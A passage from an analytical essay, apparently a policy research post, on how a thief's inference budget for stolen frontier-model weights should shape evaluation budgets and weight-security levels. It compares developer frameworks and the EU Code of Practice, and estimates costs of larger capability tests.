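The case for SL3 deserves more trust than the case for SL4 because it uses AISI's estimates, which are rough but come from tests. The case for SL4 relies on a projected horizon eight times as long as the longest task in AISI's suite. If the horizon grew by a factor of only the square root of seven over the last step, it would reach 37 hours and the state agency would fall just short of its threshold. It would be sensible to run longer tests before paying for SL4. A hundred attempts at a billion tokens each would cost about $20,000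 at AISI's average price and $120,000 at its highest. Building suitable tasks, each of which would take an expert a week to complete, might well be harder than paying for the tokens.

The answer also changes over time. If the thief's cost per token falls threefold in a year, the criminal group can buy 1.4 times as many tokens after four months, which lengthens the stolen model's horizon from 14 hours to about 18. The alternative improves faster. If its horizon at this budget doubles every three months, it rises from 4 hours to 10 in about four months, and the group no longer needs stolen weights for a ten-hour task. Cheaper inference would matter more for a model that stayed ahead for years or was just short of a threshold when it was stolen.

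### The gap in months of progress

The difference between the developer's test and the criminal group's budget can also be expressed in time. A twentyfold budget lengthened the horizon sevenfold, which is about 2.8 doublings, since 2^2.8 ≈ 7. AISI's two trends convert these doublings into months:

| Trend | Time per doubling | Time for 2.8 doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 million tokens per task | 4.7 months | About 13 months |
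| 50 million tokens per task (60% steeper) | About 2.9 months | About 8 months |

The results differ because they measure different intervals. The developer would have to wait thirteen months for a new model that does with 2.5 million tokens what this one already does with 50 million. The best models would have had a two-hour horizon at 50 million tokens eight months ago, so a criminal group with stolen weights and that budget could have reached then the level that the developer is measuring only now.

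This arithmetic is illustrative. It covers narrow hacking tasks and assumes that both trends are steady, so it doesn't mean that extra inference puts a model 8 or 13 months ahead in general. On medical conversations, where the curves were flat, the same calculation would give almost no lead.

### Headroom before training ends

A thief could take the weights at any point from the first day of training, so the developer has to build its defences for a model it can't yet test. Early versions are a poor guide to the final capability curve, because a model learns to make good use of long reasoning late, during post-training. The developer therefore needs headroom, a margin between the capability it has measured and the capability its security is built for.

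Anthropic's original 2023 policy included a sixfold buffer in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), so that tests would give warning well before a model crossed a threshold. In a review a year later, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of that kind. Some of the tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic replaced the buffer with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely adversaries and to estimate informally how further development would change the results.

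Extra inference can use up a buffer in training compute. By Ord's rule of thumb, each order of magnitude of extra inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training. A sixfold buffer is 0.78 orders of magnitude, so about 13 times the tested inference budget would use it up. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a 20-fold increase, which exceeds that threshold.

The original policy also had a rule to use 1% of compute for elicitation. If that meant training compute, a run of 10²⁶ operations, costing about $140 million, would have had an elicitation budget of about $1.4 million. Anthropic dropped this figure along with the buffer, saying that specific methods soon become outdated.

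A developer that uses its last model's measured gain from a larger budget as the estimate for its next model will set the estimate too low if newer models make better use of inference. On AISI's trends, horizons grow about sixfold in a year with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and seventeenfold with 50 million. If this year's model has a horizon seven times as long with the larger budget as with the smaller one, next year's would have one about 20 times as long. Headroom based on this year's model would then be too small by a factor of nearly three.

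The true shortfall may be smaller. AISI's weaker model was about seven months behind the best ones at the small budget, so these trends predict that its horizon would grow only 3.6-fold with the larger budget. It grew sixfold, almost as much as the best models' horizon. On some of the benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues used, newer models gained no more from extra tokens than older ones. A developer should therefore remeasure the gain on each new model, starting with unfinished versions, and treat the old figure as a minimum for hacking.

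Some company rules apply before a model is finished. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had found an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached this threshold in hacking. Google sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels to warn it if a model might cross a critical level before the next full assessment. It can move these alert thresholds or test more often when progress is fast, but it doesn't publish how far below the critical levels they are. It also says it may choose the specific protections only once a model has reached a threshold, which could be too late for defences that take a long time to build.

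### What current rules require

GovAI counts 12 companies that have published frameworks of this kind. These frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The most detailed public rules are in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the relevant part. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets such laws.

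None of these documents gives a figure for a thief's inference budget:

| Rules | Inference compute in tests | Effect of an inference budget on required weight security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Testers must match the elicitation abilities of likely misusers | Indirect, through the model's capabilities |
| Google, April 2026 | "Appropriate" inference compute | Indirect, through the capability level reached |
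| Anthropic, July 2026 | No rule | None stated |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | No budget, but results count as a lower bound | None stated |

The Code comes closest to the six-step estimate. It requires developers to write scenarios for each serious risk and to match the elicitation abilities of the people who misuse the model in those scenarios. It lists changes to test-time compute among the ways to do this. If a scenario includes a government with stolen weights and a data centre, the developer should test the model with that government's resources in mind. The Code also requires enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and a safety margin in case the tests fail to bring out everything the model can do.

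The link to security is less direct. Developers must set a Security Goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, taking into account the "current and expected capabilities" of their models. A larger test budget can therefore affect security by revealing more capability, but the Code doesn't specify what level of protection a given result requires. The minimum list of attackers includes insiders and groups of about ten professionals who spend up to €1 million. This list is close to RAND's OC3, and the €1 million again covers only the theft.

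The Code exempts a model from the security rules if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model, but it doesn't specify the inference budget for this comparison. A closed model could score below an open-weight one with 2.5 million tokens and above it with 50 million. Its developer could then claim the exemption using a test at the smaller budget, while a thief with a larger budget would still gain from stealing the model.

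The budgets in developers' tests vary. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies with the Code's requirements. It noted flexible token limits in hacking tests, and tests of weapons knowledge that counted a success in any of five attempts. Five attempts would reveal an ability with a 2% success rate only about 10% of the time, and a thief could make far more attempts.

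Google ties security to test results most directly. If extra inference takes a model over a critical capability level in a test, the recommended security level changes. Google also allows weaker security when the model isn't meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker protection. This is another way of subtracting the value of the thief's best alternative from the value of the stolen weights.

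Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that theft won't significantly increase the risk of catastrophic harm. When considering help with new chemical or biological weapons, it imagines a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates. That money could buy a great deal of inference, but Anthropic doesn't tell testers to spend a comparable amount. A developer could include a thief's inference budget in its argument, though the policy doesn't require this.

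Both companies include the cost of running the model in their thresholds for automated AI research. Google's applies if a model can replace a research team at roughly the same total cost. Anthropic's applies if models can replace all its researchers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI makes progress accelerate dramatically. A model that cost 50 times as much as the human staff would exceed both cost limits, though a government might still pay for it. The limits make sense for a thief who needs a lot of research, which would be enormously expensive at that price. But if the thief's costs fell threefold a year, 50 times the human cost would become five times in about two years.

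As a precaution, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold when its tests couldn't rule this out. However, the new framework's security section describes one set of controls, such as encryption, access limits and monitoring, with no stronger ones for models in higher risk tiers. OpenAI is rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* but says that the document remains the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), so a larger test budget could still affect security by changing a model's rating there.

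The Code and OpenAI also differ on when to repeat an assessment. The Code lists an increase in inference compute as a reason to update a model's safety report. OpenAI's examples include further post-training, new integrations and serious incidents, but not an increase in inference compute. Both approaches depend on the developer noticing a change, and the developer wouldn't see a thief increase the inference budget on a stolen copy.

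### Projecting results to larger budgets

With the performance curves Brown proposed, a reader could see whether a model was still improving at the largest budget tested and extend the line towards what a state could spend. Cerruti, in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, wants safety tests to include such projections. He argues that a model that looks safe in a limited test may become unsafe when an attacker uses more compute, adapts to failures and keeps spending as long as doing so is worthwhile. Such an attacker might generate many versions of a prompt or use other models to improve an attack.

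The idea of spending for as long as it pays gives a way to choose the budget. Suppose success is worth W dollars to the attacker, and each tenfold increase in budget raises the chance of success by b. At a budget of B, one more dollar raises the chance by b/(B ln 10). The attacker should stop when that dollar brings in less than a dollar of expected gain, which happens at

B = bW / ln 10 ≈ 0.43 bW

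If a tenfold increase in budget adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, an attacker should spend up to about $430,000 on a target worth $10 million, or about $4,300 on one worth $100,000. A test that stops at $100 per task fits an attacker whose target is worth about $2,300. The formula assumes that each tenfold increase keeps adding the same number of points and that the attacker can afford to spend that much. It is also hard to apply to governments, which rarely put a price on getting into a rival's network.

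Projections can be too high or too low. Extrapolating from GLM-5.2's early progress in AISI's simulated attack would have overestimated the model, because it stalled at step 11. Treating failures at 10 million tokens as final would have underestimated models that solved some hacking tasks only with 50 million.

Projecting from $100 to $10 million is still guesswork, but testers can check how well shorter projections work by setting aside their results at the largest budget, predicting them from the smaller ones and measuring the error. If the method works over one tenfold increase, it is reasonable to project one more, with a wide range. Assuming that results stay flat beyond the last measured point gives a low estimate, and extending the trend in a straight line gives a higher one. In the worked example, the low estimate leads to SL3 and the higher one to SL4, so the developer has to find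 out whether results keep rising with budget.

### The cost of larger tests

Axios reported in July that rapidly rising compute costs were already putting financial pressure on the researchers who test leading models. McFadyen and colleagues accept that testing over a wide range of budgets is expensive but consider it necessary.

Even testers who make as many attempts as a thief still need projections. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that a thief with 100 independent attempts has less than an even chance of success. The model's chance of success per attempt must then be below about 0.7%. To show this by testing alone, the developer would need about 430 attempts with no successes, more than four times as many as the thief would make.

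But a tester doesn't need to run every task at every budget. Most tasks can stop at a small budget, and only a few of the most informative ones need to go further:

| Cost per run | Tasks | Runs per task | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 100 | 5 | $5,000 |
| $100 | 20 | 5 | $10,000 |
| $1,000 | 4 | 5 | $20,000 |
| $10,000 | 1 | 5 | $50,000 |

This hypothetical plan costs $85,000, while running all 100 tasks five times at $10,000 per run would cost $5 million. Five runs of one task are too few to measure the success rate precisely, but they can show whether the model is still making progress. The $85,000 is less than a thousandth of the estimated $140 million cost of a large training run. An outside tester with a small grant might still struggle to pay for the plan, so the developer would probably have to supply the compute.

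### Would every model need the highest level?

Assuming a larger budget can lower the required security as well as raise it, because the thief can also do more with the models already available. In the worked example, the state agency can already do ten-hour tasks with the weaker model and a billion tokens, so stealing the better one adds nothing for those tasks. A large enough budget would make it seem that any model could do anything, and that all weights need SL5, only if the estimate left out these alternatives. A model that is worse than some open-weight model at every budget needs no protection from thieves on these grounds.

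The gains from a larger inference budget also plateau, since more compute can't replace missing knowledge or laboratory work. Each attacker's budget is limited too, either by the number of chips it has or by the value of the target.

For the remaining models, which are clearly ahead of every alternative on tasks that matter to a state, a high security requirement may be correct even if the developer can't yet meet it. The people who spoke to the *Financial Times* placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, while the projection in the example calls for SL4. A developer in that position can delay the model until its security catches up, or go ahead and explain publicly why it accepts the risk. Anthropic now promises such explanations in risk reports every three to six months, and those reports would be an obvious place to publish the inference budget it assumed for a thief.
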